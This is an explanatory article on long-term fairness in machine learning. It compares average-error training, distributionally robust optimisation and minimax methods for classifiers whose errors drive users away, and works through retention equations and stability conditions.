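# Static fairness-aware training versus dynamics-aware reinforcement learning when a classifier changes its future population

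## How can a classifier change the population it will serve next?

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories, such as recorded speech to words or loan applicants to "will repay" or "will default". Machine learning builds one by fitting its parameters to examples, and the standard theory assumes that the examples come from a fixed source. This assumption fails when the people who supply the examples react to the classifier. Research on how this affects different social groups is called long-term fairness, which *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) describes as fair decision-making where the decisions alter the population itself. A company training a classifier under these conditions can fit each new version to its current data, perhaps with a fairness criterion added, or it can choose each version for its effect on who remains in the population several versions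 later.

A speech recogniser that a company offers to people with many accents will make more errors on some accents than on others. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine openly available recognisers on crowd-sourced recordings from six accent groups, and all nine did worst on Indian and African accents. The most even of the nine had a word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken) of 4.4% on its best accent and 8.0% on its worst. Whisper-large-v3, an OpenAI model, reached 19.0% on Indian accents, and its error rate on its worst accent was more than five times that on its best.

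Some people who encounter these errors give up. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) asked 215 speakers of under-represented US dialects what they do when a voice system fails to understand them. Most (82.8%) said they repeat themselves, and 49.8% said they stop using the technology. But respondents chose these answers from a list of coping strategies, and all described themselves as regular users of voice technology, so for many "stopping" may have meant abandoning one device or task. The survey also had no comparison group of mainstream speakers. One interviewee with an African accent in *It's not a representation of me* (2025) did abandon a voice assistant outright after repeated failures.

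Users who leave stop supplying recordings, so the next training set contains fewer examples of the accents the model handled poorly. The company then retrains the model on data from its current users. If it minimizes average error, each group counts in proportion to its size. A group that has shrunk therefore has less influence on the parameters, and where improving accuracy on one accent reduces it on another, the new model is less accurate on the rarer accent and more accurate on the more common one. More speakers of the rarer accent then leave, so the next training set is even more unbalanced. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) call low average loss combined with high loss for a small group "representation disparity", and its growth over rounds of retraining "disparity amplification".

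The company may not notice because, as *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) points out, the recogniser receives input only from the people who stayed. Its overall accuracy can even improve, as *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2020) notes. Suppose 80% of users have an error rate of 5% and the other 20% have one of 20%, for an average of 8%. If the second group shrinks to 10% of users while its error rate climbs to 22%, the average falls to 6.7%. The company could break the loop at this point by asking for the missing recordings, since 75.5% of those who answered Liang and Wassink's survey said they would give voice samples to improve recognition.

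### The arithmetic of staying and leaving

A group is any set of people whom the classifier may serve differently from others, such as speakers with a particular accent, whether or not the company knows who belongs to it. Loss scores a single prediction, in the simplest case as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Group risk is the expected loss on a group's members, which equals the group's error rate under this simple loss. The retention rate is the share of a group's current users who are still present in the next round.

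Participation density is the fraction of a group's potential users who are active. If 1,000 people could use the recogniser and 600 do, the density is 0.6. This differs from the group's share of the user base, which would stay the same if every group lost half its users, even though every density would halve. Chen, Li and Zhang (2023) therefore set their goal in terms of density in *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*. They want every group's density to approach 1, which rules out groups being equal because everyone has left.

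Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, write the expected number of users in a group as

N(t+1) = N(t)·π + β

where N(t) is the number of current users, π the retention rate and β the number of new arrivals per round. Hashimoto and colleagues use the same form and make π a decreasing function of group risk; the simplest choice is π = 1 − risk, so that a group with a 10% error rate loses 10% of its users each round.

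A group's size stops changing when departures equal arrivals. With retention rate π and β arrivals per round, setting N(t+1) = N(t) = N gives N = Nπ + β, so the equilibrium size is N = β/(1−π). If π is constant and below 1, the group's distance from equilibrium is multiplied by π each round, so the group converges to this size from any starting point. Two groups with the same β but retention rates of 0.9 and 0.8 therefore approach 10β and 5β users. The first group ends up twice as large because equilibrium size is inversely proportional to the departure rate, which is 10% for the first group and 20% for the second. Nearer full retention, a smaller increase has the same effect, since raising π from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the equilibrium size from 10β to 20β.

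If retention rates are fixed, the gap between the groups grows and then levels off. In the feedback loop, retention rates change because each retraining responds to the new mix of users. If the smaller group's retention falls from 0.8 to 0.7, its steady-state size drops from 5β to about 3.3β, and the next classifier will give it even less weight. Whether this process stabilizes depends on the training criterion, and training on average error can make even two equal groups unequal.

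A group's future size also depends on how newcomers arrive. If a constant number β join each round, the group never falls below β, however bad the service. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a platform without this minimum. Of its 1,000 users, 495 belong to a group whose members each have a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation in each round, and 505 to a group with a 50% chance. Users who receive none leave and are replaced by newcomers drawn from each group in proportion to its current share. The first group's expected share falls from 49.5% to 47% in a single round and keeps falling toward zero. With the same retention rates but equal, constant arrivals, it would settle at about 45%.

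### Who is present, and what they are like

The recogniser changes the mix of people who use it without changing how they speak. Someone with a Nigerian accent speaks the same way whether or not they use it. Pagan and colleagues call this a sampling feedback loop, and they give another example from college admissions, where a group with low admission rates one year may send fewer applicants the next.

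Decisions can also change the people they affect. In a well-known model of lending that Creager and colleagues restate, an applicant's credit score rises after a repaid loan, falls after a default and stays the same if the bank refuses the loan. A bank that lends generously to a group with many defaults can therefore lower that group's average score, even if the group's members stay the same. Refusals can also do harm because they deny people the chance to build a credit history, a concern that *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) discusses. In such settings, the key quantity is often the qualification rate, which is the share of a group with the favourable true label, such as applicants who would repay. Wealth and skill can change in the same way.

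The two kinds of drift can overlap. Zhang and colleagues consider a group in which people the classifier misjudges leave faster than the rest. This changes the qualification rate among those who remain, even though no individual has become more or less qualified. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because keeping people on a platform is a different aim from improving their prospects. Most of what follows concerns the first kind of drift, changes in who is present.

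### One round at a time, or several

A static method optimises a criterion on the current data only, and the company reruns it when the data change. The criterion can be average loss, the loss of the worst-served group, or average loss under a rule that equalises some rate between groups. Chen and colleagues object that static methods are myopic because the best classifier for today's users may not be the best for the whole run. A dynamics-aware method chooses classifiers by their effect on the population over several future rounds.

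Many dynamics-aware methods come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which sequence of choices leads to good results over time. The state describes the situation at the start of a round, which for the speech recogniser could be the participation density of each accent group. The action is the choice made in that round, such as which recogniser to release or, in finer detail, what it outputs for each user. The reward is a number that scores the round, such as the sum of the densities. The states, actions and rewards, together with the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action, make up a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The MDP in the user retention experiments tracks each user separately.

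*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual aim as maximizing the expected sum of rewards, with the reward t rounds ahead multiplied by γ to the power t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 gives distant rounds almost full weight, while a value of 0 counts only the present round.

Planning ahead does not by itself favour the group with the higher error rate. Suppose two accent groups each gain β new users per period, and users leave at a rate equal to their group's error rate. Recogniser A has error rates of 10% and 20% on the two groups, and recogniser B has 13% and 15%. Under A the groups settle at 10β and 5β users. On that mix A has the lower average error, 13.3% against 13.7%, so a company that retrains for average error keeps A. Under B the groups would settle at about 7.7β and 6.7β. A planner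 whose reward is the total number of users also keeps A, since 15β is more than 14.4β. A planner whose reward is the size of the smaller group picks B, but so does a static rule that minimises the highest group error rate.

So the horizon and the objective are separate choices, and a fair comparison of methods has to treat them separately. With planning, a company might accept worse average performance now to keep speakers whose recordings will improve the next recogniser. To do this, it has to learn something about how people respond without being able to observe those who have left.

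### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative when acting on it changes later outcomes or data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the term into machine learning and applied it to models whose deployment changes the distribution of the data.

"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a borrower will default, charges a high interest rate as a result, and so makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from deploying it returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data that results from its own deployment. When repeated retraining converges, it finds a stable model, which may not be optimal.

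An optimal model is also not necessarily fair. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish two ways to lower the loss: learning, which fits the present data better, and steering, which moves the population to where prediction is easier. A speech recogniser that drove away everyone whose speech it transcribed poorly would achieve a low loss by steering.

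The basic framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whenever the company deploys it. User retention violates this assumption because the number of users in the next round, N(t+1), depends on the current number, N(t), as well as on the classifier. The assumption becomes reasonable if the company leaves each model in place until the number of users settles. With constant arrivals, it settles at β/(1−π), which depends on the model but not on the initial number of users.

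## Why does training on average error shrink the group it serves worst?

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the parameters with the lowest average loss on the available data. With two groups, that average is

average loss = s·R₁ + (1 − s)·R₂

where s is the first group's share of users and R₁ and R₂ are the two group risks. The shares set an exchange rate between the groups. If the first group makes up 90% of users, a change that cuts its risk by 1 percentage point lowers the average as long as it adds less than 9 points to the second group's risk. At a share of 95%, the limit is 19 points.

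If training finds the lowest average risk, a group that gains share never ends up with a higher risk. Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) prove this for two groups by contradiction in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*. Suppose the first group grew and the retrained model had a higher risk on it. Each model was the best available for its own mix of users, so comparing the two averages shows that the second group's risk must have risen by at least as much. The new model would then be worse for both groups, so it could not have the lowest average on any mix. By the same argument, a group that loses share never ends up with a lower risk.

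The group's risk may stay the same, though, if one model is best for everyone. If its risk does rise, the increase may be too small to start a spiral. Hashimoto and colleagues worked out how large the increase has to be.

### When equal treatment is unstable

A fixed point is a set of group sizes that stay the same after one round of training, departures and arrivals. It is stable if small deviations from it die out and unstable if they grow. Small deviations are unavoidable in practice, because a few more speakers of one accent will sign up by chance, or training will end on slightly different parameters. Hashimoto and colleagues assume unlimited training data in this part of their analysis, so any instability they find comes from training on average error rather than from sampling noise, which only starts the deviations.

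The stability of a fixed point depends on how each group's next size responds to a small change in each group's present size. The Jacobian is the matrix of these responses. Each of its eigenvalues is the factor by which a small deviation in a particular direction is multiplied each round. The fixed point is stable if the absolute values of the eigenvalues are all below 1, and unstable if any is above 1.

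The case that looks safest has K groups of equal size with the same risk R. Even this fixed point is unstable if

ρ(G·H⁻¹·Gᵀ) > K·(1 − π(R)) / |π′(R)|

for any strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upward at least as sharply as some parabola. The symbols are:

- G has one row per group, which holds the gradient of that group's risk (how fast the risk changes as each parameter moves).
- H is the Hessian of the average risk, the matrix of its second derivatives. The larger it is, the less the parameters move when the mix of users changes.
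- ρ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix in brackets.
- π(R) is the retention rate at risk R, and |π′(R)| is how steeply retention falls as risk rises.

The condition can be rearranged as π + |π′|·ρ/K > 1. The left side is the factor by which a small gap between the groups is multiplied each round. The first term is the part of the old gap that carries over, because a fraction π of the extra users stay. The second term is the new gap that retraining adds by serving the larger group slightly better.

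Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate this with a simple example. Every user has a number, −1 in one group and +1 in the other, and the model is a single number θ. A user with number z incurs the loss (θ − z)². ERM sets θ to the average of the users' numbers. When the groups are the same size, that average is 0 and every user has a loss of 1. The retention rate is exp(−loss), so 36.8% of each group stays each round. If β new users join each group per round, each group settles at about 1.58β users.

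At θ = 0, the risk of the group at −1 has a slope of 2 and the risk of the group at +1 has a slope of −2. The Hessian is 2, so its inverse is 1/2 (the paper prints 1/2 as the Hessian, but its result is correct). G·H⁻¹·Gᵀ is then a 2×2 matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −2 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0 and 4, so the left side of the condition is 4. The right side is 2(1 − e⁻¹)/e⁻¹ = 2(e − 1), or about 3.44, which is smaller, so equal treatment is unstable. The growth factor is 3/e, about 1.10, so a small gap doubles roughly every seven rounds.

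Suppose the group at +1 becomes larger than the other. As θ moves towards +1, that group's loss approaches 0 and almost nobody leaves, so it gains nearly β users every round. The other group's loss approaches 4, and only 1.8% of its users stay each round. Its size levels off at about 1.02β users, almost all of them new arrivals. Its share of all users therefore tends to zero, although the group never disappears.

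This outcome depends on how readily users leave, and perhaps surprisingly, quicker departures can keep the groups balanced. If retention were exp(−2·loss), only 13.5% of each group would stay under equal treatment. The growth factor would be 5/e², about 0.68, so small gaps would close. Most users in any round would be newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from both groups and so restore the balance. A very lopsided starting population would still end with one group dominant.

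Equal treatment is less stable when the model estimates a median instead of a mean. The loss is now the distance |θ − z|, and with equal groups every θ between −1 and +1 has the same average loss, because any step towards one group is an equal step away from the other. A single extra user at +1 moves the best θ to +1, which gives the larger group a loss of 0 and the smaller one a loss of 2. Under squared loss, a 51% share moves θ only to 0.02. Because even the smallest imbalance causes the full jump, no retention function can make equal treatment stable. Hashimoto and colleagues also tried three groups centred on the corners of a triangle, and under ERM the only stable fixed points were the corners, where one group dominates. In their simulated classification task, two groups that started out equal also became unequal.

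### Accuracy as evolutionary fitness

The condition above is local, in that it describes what happens close to equality. Saig and Rosenfeld obtain results for the whole range of mixes by using evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study competing populations. They treat a group's accuracy, under the classifier trained on the current mix, as its evolutionary fitness. A group with above-average accuracy gains share and a group with below-average accuracy loses it. Their simulations use the rule

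new share = old share × (1 + group accuracy) / (1 + average accuracy)

In one example, a linear classifier trained on a 70/30 mix of two groups is about 97% accurate on the larger group and 78% on the smaller. The larger group's accuracy is above the 91.3% average, so its share of the population rises from 70% to 72.1% in one round.

This model lacks the constant arrivals that kept every group above a minimum size. Existing users bring in new ones, for instance when satisfied users invite friends from their own group, so a small group recruits few people and its share can fall towards zero. If one group grows by 1% per round and another by 2%, the slower group is heading for exclusion in this sense, even though it gains users every round.

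A company that never retrains its classifier also ends up excluding groups. Each group's accuracy stays constant, so the group with the highest accuracy eventually makes up the whole population, unless another group ties with it exactly.

Groups can coexist when the classifier is retrained, but not stably. Saig and Rosenfeld first consider ideal retraining, in which each new classifier has the lowest error rate of any permitted classifier on the exact current mix of groups. There may be a mix at which the retrained classifier is equally accurate on every group, and a population exactly at that mix would stay there. But every such mix is unstable, so a small change can move the population further away from it. If no two groups have the same best classifier, only one group survives in every stable outcome.

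On a plot of overall accuracy against the first group's share of the population, each classifier is a straight line, because its overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies on the two groups, weighted by their shares. Ideal retraining picks the highest line at each share, and the upper edge of these lines is a curve that sags in the middle. The curve's slope is the first group's accuracy minus the second's, so when the better-served group grows, the population moves up the curve until only one group remains. The groups can coexist only at the curve's lowest point, and which one survives depends on which side of that point the population starts. The lowest point need not be at 50%, so the group that starts larger does not always survive.

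For two groups, the result holds for any retention functions that rise with accuracy, even if these differ between groups. For more than two, Saig and Rosenfeld prove it only for straight-line functions with a common slope. The result also describes only the eventual outcome, which could take a long time to reach. Under the update rule above, a one-point accuracy gap shifts an evenly split population by about 0.13 percentage points per round, though real users might react much faster or slower.

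The surviving groups always have equal accuracy at equilibrium, so an audit of current users would show no disparity. PaperNotes' summary of the conference version, *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, describes such an experiment on income prediction for people in California, New York and Texas. The simulated New York group dropped out at around time step 316, and the accuracy gap between groups narrowed from about 2% to 0.2%, but only because the worst-served group had left.

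### How imperfect training can keep both groups

Ideal retraining minimises the error rate on unlimited data. Real training usually minimises a loss that is easier to optimise, on a limited sample. Saig and Rosenfeld construct cases where this difference is enough to keep both groups in the population.

The first case uses the hinge loss, a common substitute for the error rate that penalises a misclassified example more the further it lies on the wrong side of the boundary. Each user is a point on a line from −1 to +1, and the correct label is positive above 0 and negative below. In group A, most examples are negative and far from 0, while the few positive ones cluster just above 0. Group B is the mirror image. With a strong enough penalty on large parameters, a classifier trained on one group alone puts the boundary too far into the rarer class. When the classifier is trained on an even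 mix of the two groups, these biases cancel, so the boundary falls at 0 and both groups are classified perfectly.

If A now grows a little, negative examples become more common and the boundary moves above 0. Most of the resulting errors fall on A's positive examples, because most of B's lie further out. A therefore becomes less accurate than B and shrinks back, whereas under ideal retraining, growth helps the group that grows.

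The effect depends on the strength of the penalty. In Saig and Rosenfeld's version with a 75/25 class split, coexistence is unstable at a penalty of 10 and stable at 100. At 1,000 the even mix is still stable, but a group that starts below about 20% of users shrinks towards zero. Two companies with the same users and the same loss could therefore end up with different populations because they chose different penalties without considering this effect.

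Memorising wrong labels can have a similar effect. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each example the label of the most similar training example, so it copies labelling mistakes too. Suppose 80% of each group's examples belong to one class, where a fifth of the labels are wrong, and the rest belong to a second class, where all the labels are correct. Suppose also that A's common class is B's rare one. If everyone belongs to A, the paper's formulas give an accuracy of 74.4% on A but 80% on any B user who joins. B therefore grows until the groups are equal, at which point both have an accuracy of 73.1%. This coexistence is stable even though each group would get slightly higher accuracy alone. If the classifier instead takes a vote among three neighbours, coexistence can be both stable and better for both groups.

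Neural networks can memorise their training data too, and Saig and Rosenfeld tested whether this matters using MNIST, which contains 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Group A had four even digits for every odd one, and group B had the reverse. They changed a fifth of the labels on each group's common digits, which capped the achievable accuracy at 84%. They then trained a convolutional network on different mixes of the two groups and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. The groups had a stable coexistence point with a test accuracy of 80.4%. Training accuracy, counting the wrong labels as correct, was 98.7%, which suggests that the network had memorised them.

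When the training sample is limited, a mix of groups can lower the error rate and still be unstable. In another of their constructions, a classifier trained on 40 examples from one group has an expected error rate of at least 0.31%, while one trained on 40 examples from an even mix has at most 0.002%. The population still drifts away from the even mix, even though that state is better for everyone.

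They found the same pattern with CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. Group A had the original images and group B had mirror images of them. A network trained on one group alone was 92.6% accurate on that group, and one trained on an even mix was 93.5% accurate on both, presumably because the mirrored images worked as extra training data. But the even mix was unstable under ordinary retraining.

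Saig and Rosenfeld propose correcting this by training as if the population had drifted the other way. If the target is 50/50 and the actual mix is 60/40, the company weights the examples so that they count as 40/60. They prove that, for ideal retraining, this makes the unstable coexistence point stable, and in simulation it also worked on the CIFAR-10 groups. The company has to know who belongs to which group and what the target mix is. Knowing the direction of the drift is then enough, so the company does not have to search over future rounds.

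These results show that ordinary training can keep two groups, but they show less about how often it does. Saig and Rosenfeld designed the MNIST label noise so that each group would compensate for the other's errors, and they simulated the users' reactions in both image experiments. There is no particular reason to expect the errors on two real accents to compensate for each other in this way.

### What decides whether a group survives

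ERM, then, does not always eliminate a group or shrink it to little more than its new arrivals. Without constant arrivals, the outcome for two groups depends on how accuracy changes near the mix where the classifier is equally accurate on both. If one group grows slightly and the classifier becomes less accurate on it than on the other, that group shrinks back and both survive. If the classifier becomes more accurate on it, the group keeps growing. With constant arrivals, accuracy on a growing group can rise somewhat without causing runaway growth, as long as the growth factor stays below 1.

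Whether training on average error shrinks the worst-served group depends largely on whether the groups need different parameters. If one set of parameters minimises every group's risk, all the gradients in G are zero, and so is the left side of Hashimoto and colleagues' condition. The growth factor then equals the retention rate, and gaps close. A speech recogniser flexible enough to learn a new accent without getting worse at the others would come close to this. A single straight boundary, or a single number θ, is much less able to fit every group at once.

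*Stay or Stray* (2026) gives a condition under which both groups of users in a two-group recommender system converge to full participation. It uses the inner product of the groups' average feature vectors, after a rescaling that accounts for the spread of the features and how many of each group participate. The condition holds if this inner product stays below zero by some margin at every level of participation. The groups are then different enough for the system to tell them apart and serve both well. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so groups that fail it may still survive.

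A company could check some of this before release. Saig and Rosenfeld trained their CIFAR-10 network on a range of mixes, from all A to all B in steps of ten percentage points, and measured its accuracy on each group for every mix. The curves show whether accuracy on a group rises or falls as its share of the training data grows. Drawing them requires data labelled by group, which a company with millions of anonymous speakers may not have.

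## When do distributionally robust and minimax training keep a group, and when do they fail?

Training on average error gives a group less weight as it shrinks. A company can avoid this by minimising the risk of whichever group currently has the highest risk, because that objective does not depend on group sizes. In the earlier example with users at −1 and +1, this rule keeps θ at 0 whether the split is 50/50 or 99/1, so both groups have the same retention rate and no spiral starts.

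This approach, minimax fairness, needs a group label for every training example. Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to protect groups without knowing who belonged to them or how many groups there were, so they used distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). DRO minimises the worst average loss over all data distributions within a set distance of the observed one.

### Covering a group that nobody has labelled

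In the observed data every user has a weight of 1. Raising some weights and lowering others, while keeping their average at 1, produces a different distribution. The chi-square divergence measures how different it is:

divergence = average of (weight − 1)²

A ball of radius r contains every reweighting whose divergence is at most r. For each candidate classifier, DRO finds the reweighting in the ball that gives the highest average loss. It then picks the classifier for which this loss is lowest.

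If a group's share of users is α, one possible reweighting gives its members a weight of 1/α and everyone else 0. When α is at most 1/2, no squared change in weight is larger than (1/α − 1)², so a ball with this radius contains that reweighting. The worst-case loss over the ball is therefore at least as high as the group's risk. This holds for every group with a share of α or more, so the company needs only a lower bound on the smallest group's share.

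For a group with a 20% share, the radius is (5 − 1)² = 16. For a 5% share it is (20 − 1)² = 361. The larger ball also contains many more reweightings that have nothing to do with any group. A ball of radius r includes every reweighting that puts all the weight on a fraction 1/(1+r) of users, which is 5.9% of them at a radius of 16 and 0.28% at 361. So a company that sets the radius to protect one user in 20 also trains against a reweighting that counts only the worst-served one in 362. A tighter calculation, which averages the squared changes instead of bounding each one, shows that a radius of 1/α − 1 is enough for a group with share α. That gives 4 and 19 for these two groups, so the ball still has to grow as the group shrinks.

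Searching through reweightings is slow, so Hashimoto and colleagues use an equivalent "dual" form:

worst-case loss = minimum over η of { C·√(average of [loss − η]₊²) + η }

Here [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and C is √(1 + r), or about 4.1 for a radius of 16. (Their paper has an extra factor of 2 in front of r. *DORO*, by Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), gives the constant without it, which fits this definition of divergence.) Users whose loss is below the cutoff η have no influence on the parameters. The formula squares any excess above the cutoff, so a user with an excess of 2 adds four times as much to the average as one with an excess of 1. The company can fix η, train by ordinary gradient descent, and then search for the best η.

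The cutoff η can exclude every user except those the classifier gets clearly wrong. In one simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues set η to 0.95 with the logistic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The classifier therefore learned only from users whose correct label it gave a probability below 39%.

This works best when everyone in a group has about the same loss, because the cutoff then removes entire better-served groups. Hashimoto and colleagues show this with the median problem, where 90% of users are in the group at −1. ERM again fits the majority, while DRO puts θ close to 0, midway between the groups.

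### From one round to many

A low risk in this round helps later only if it keeps the group large enough to count in the next one. Proposition 4 in Hashimoto and colleagues' paper says when it does. Suppose a group makes up more than a share α of current users and more than α of each round's newcomers. Suppose also that every group's retention rate is below some maximum π_max, and that the total number of users is at most the number of newcomers per round divided by 1 − π_max. The group's share then stays above α in the next round if

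π(R) ≥ 1 − (1 − π_max)·a/α

where R is the group's risk, π(R) its retention rate, and a its share of newcomers.

Suppose half of all newcomers belong to the group, α is 0.2 and π_max is 0.9. The group then needs a retention rate of at least 0.75 to keep its share from falling below α. If users leave at a rate equal to their group's error rate, the limit on that error rate is 25%, or 12.5% if only a quarter of newcomers belong to the group. The worst-case loss is an upper bound on every group's risk, so if DRO keeps that loss under the limit in every round, no group's share falls below α.

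The proposition assumes that every group's risk is already low enough, and the proof does not show that DRO can make it so. It also assumes that newcomers keep arriving in suitable proportions. The limit on a group's risk depends on the retention function and the group's share of newcomers, and the company can observe neither without labels. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice. Still, the result does not require an equal fixed point to exist, and it covers groups of unequal size.

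In simulation, DRO did better than this guarantee. On the problem with three groups at the corners of a triangle, ERM always ended with one group dominant, but under DRO the only stable outcome was equal group sizes.

### Two tests

Hashimoto and colleagues also tried DRO on the simulated classification task where ERM had made two equal groups unequal. Each group's points are drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The best straight boundary for either group is no better than chance on the other, but a third boundary is accurate on both. Each round, each group gains 1,000 users and loses a fraction of its users equal to its error rate.

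Under ERM, one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs, while DRO kept accuracy at about 80%. With 1,000 arrivals per round, a group with 80% accuracy settles at 5,000 users and one with 50% accuracy at 2,000. When Hashimoto and colleagues made one group 1% of the data, DRO's accuracy on it was 75%. DRO gave similar results for any assumed minimum group share below 0.5.

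In the other test, which used human judgements, Hashimoto and colleagues trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. There were ten systems, one trained with ERM and one with DRO for each of five mixes of the dialects. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, each retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one system. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the system's suggestions for their own writing. The test collected 1,000 responses, 50 for each combination of system and dialect.

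DRO raised median satisfaction on the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0, and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. With constant arrivals, that change in retention would double the group's eventual size. Satisfaction and retention on the majority dialect fell only slightly. Under DRO, satisfaction was higher for African-American English than for the majority dialect. Workers' comments suggest that they valued completions of slang more than completions of common words, a preference the training loss did not reflect.

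The survey answers are better evidence than a retention function chosen for convenience, but nobody in the study left a service. Hashimoto and colleagues interpolated between the five mixes and simulated the long-run dynamics from the answers. They also assigned dialects to workers at random, so many workers who retyped African-American English presumably did not speak it. Someone who speaks the dialect and writes their own messages every day might react more strongly, or might stay because they have no better alternative.

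### When the company knows the groups

With labels, the company can target the worst-served group directly. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, describe an algorithm that works as a repeated game between a "learner" and a "regulator":

1. Each group starts with a weight equal to its share of the data.
2. The learner trains the model that minimises the weighted sum of the group error rates.
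3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by exp(step size × the group's error rate), so badly served groups gain influence.
4. After many repetitions of steps 2 and 3, the final classifier picks one of the trained models at random for each prediction.

With K groups, ln K/(2ε²) full training runs are enough to bring the highest group error to within ε of the best possible. For six accents and a tolerance of one percentage point, that is about 9,000 runs. This is an upper bound, so fewer may be enough in practice. The proof assumes that every run finds the exact optimum, which is possible in linear regression. Minimising classification errors exactly is generally intractable, so Diana and colleagues call their method a "principled heuristic" for classifiers.

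The algorithm needs group labels for training but not for prediction. Groups can overlap, so a company can protect older speakers and speakers of a rare accent at the same time. A relaxed version minimises average error while keeping every group's error below a chosen limit. A company that knew how errors drive people away could set this limit at a level that keeps each group large enough.

Under minimax training, a classifier can still generalize poorly to a small group, even though the objective does not depend on the group's size. Diana and colleagues bound the gap between a group's error in the training data and its error on new people. The bound is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples from that group, so it roughly triples if the group falls from 1,000 examples to 100. The classifier may then perform worse on the group despite the full weight the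 group gets in training, and more of the group's members may leave. Steady arrivals limit this by supplying new examples.

### High losses that do not belong to a group

DRO protects whoever has high losses, on the assumption that these people make up a group. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, show how badly this can go wrong in classification. If the loss is simply 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the worst reweighting shifts weight onto the errors, whoever made up that part of the data. For the chi-square ball, the worst-case error rate is

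e + √(r·e·(1 − e))

until it reaches 1, where e is the ordinary average error rate. It depends on e alone. The classifier with the lowest average error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, and DRO picks the same classifier as ERM.

The ceiling is also very loose for this loss. With a radius of 16 and an average error of 1%, the ceiling is 41%, but a group with a 20% share could have an error rate of at most 5%, even if every error fell in that group. At that radius, the company would need an average error below about 0.38% for the ceiling to certify the 25% limit in the example above. With a radius of 361 and an average error of 1%, the ceiling is 100%, which rules out nothing.

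DRO still differed from ERM in the two-Gaussian simulation because Hashimoto and colleagues trained with the logistic loss, which grows with the size of a mistake. Hu and colleagues prove that with such losses DRO amounts to ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises the worst mistakes more heavily. This helps a minority if the worst mistakes are concentrated in it, as they were in the simulation. If the worst mistakes come from a few unusual members of a well-served group, DRO improves the model for those members instead. Hashimoto and colleagues recognised this limitation and called their approach unsuitable for decisions on loans, criminality or admissions, where the relevant groups are known.

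Errors in the data cause a similar problem. A recording with the wrong transcript has a high loss however good the recogniser is, so DRO can't distinguish it from a recording of someone with a neglected accent. Zhai and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a set of US arrest records used to predict reoffending, with 5,049 training examples and four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. DRO had lower accuracy than ERM, both on average and on the worst-served group, and its accuracy jumped up and down during training.

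They then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining 4,049 examples, DRO was accurate and stable. This alone does not show that the removed examples were faulty, since they could have come from a hard-to-predict minority. So Zhai and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. ERM got slightly worse, while DRO's accuracy and stability deteriorated sharply.

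Their remedy, DORO, ignores a fixed fraction of the examples with the highest losses in each training batch and applies DRO to the rest. It improved on DRO's accuracy and stability on COMPAS and on larger image and text datasets. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) objects that DORO's guarantee rests on assumptions about the distribution of losses, whereas robust statistics normally makes assumptions about the data. In a retention loop, if DORO discards 5% of examples and a badly served accent has shrunk to 5% of users, it may also discard everyone with that accent. This can happen even if the company chose a sensible fraction at the start, because the group shrinks over time.

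### When one classifier cannot serve both groups

The two-Gaussian simulation had a boundary that suited both groups, and DRO only had to stay near it. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tried a harder case. They drew 80% of their data from group A and 20% from group B. A straight boundary could classify either group perfectly, but no straight boundary could do so for both. People changed their features slightly in response to each classifier, and Peet-Pare and colleagues retrained it for 30 rounds. With the weakest reactions they tested, the accuracies were:

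| Method | Group A | Group B | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.3% | 54.0% | 83.4% |
| DRO | 68.7% | 67.0% | 68.4% |

DRO nearly closed the gap, but mostly by making the classifier worse for group A. Nobody could leave in this experiment. If people had left at a rate equal to their group's error rate, with newcomers arriving in the same 80/20 proportions, group B would have settled at a size about 39% larger under DRO than under ERM, and group A at a size 66% smaller. Group B's share of users would have been 19% under DRO instead of 5.5% under ERM, largely because group A was so much smaller. Whether this counts as success depends on the company's aim. A more flexible classifier, or a separate one for each group, could help more than any reweighting.

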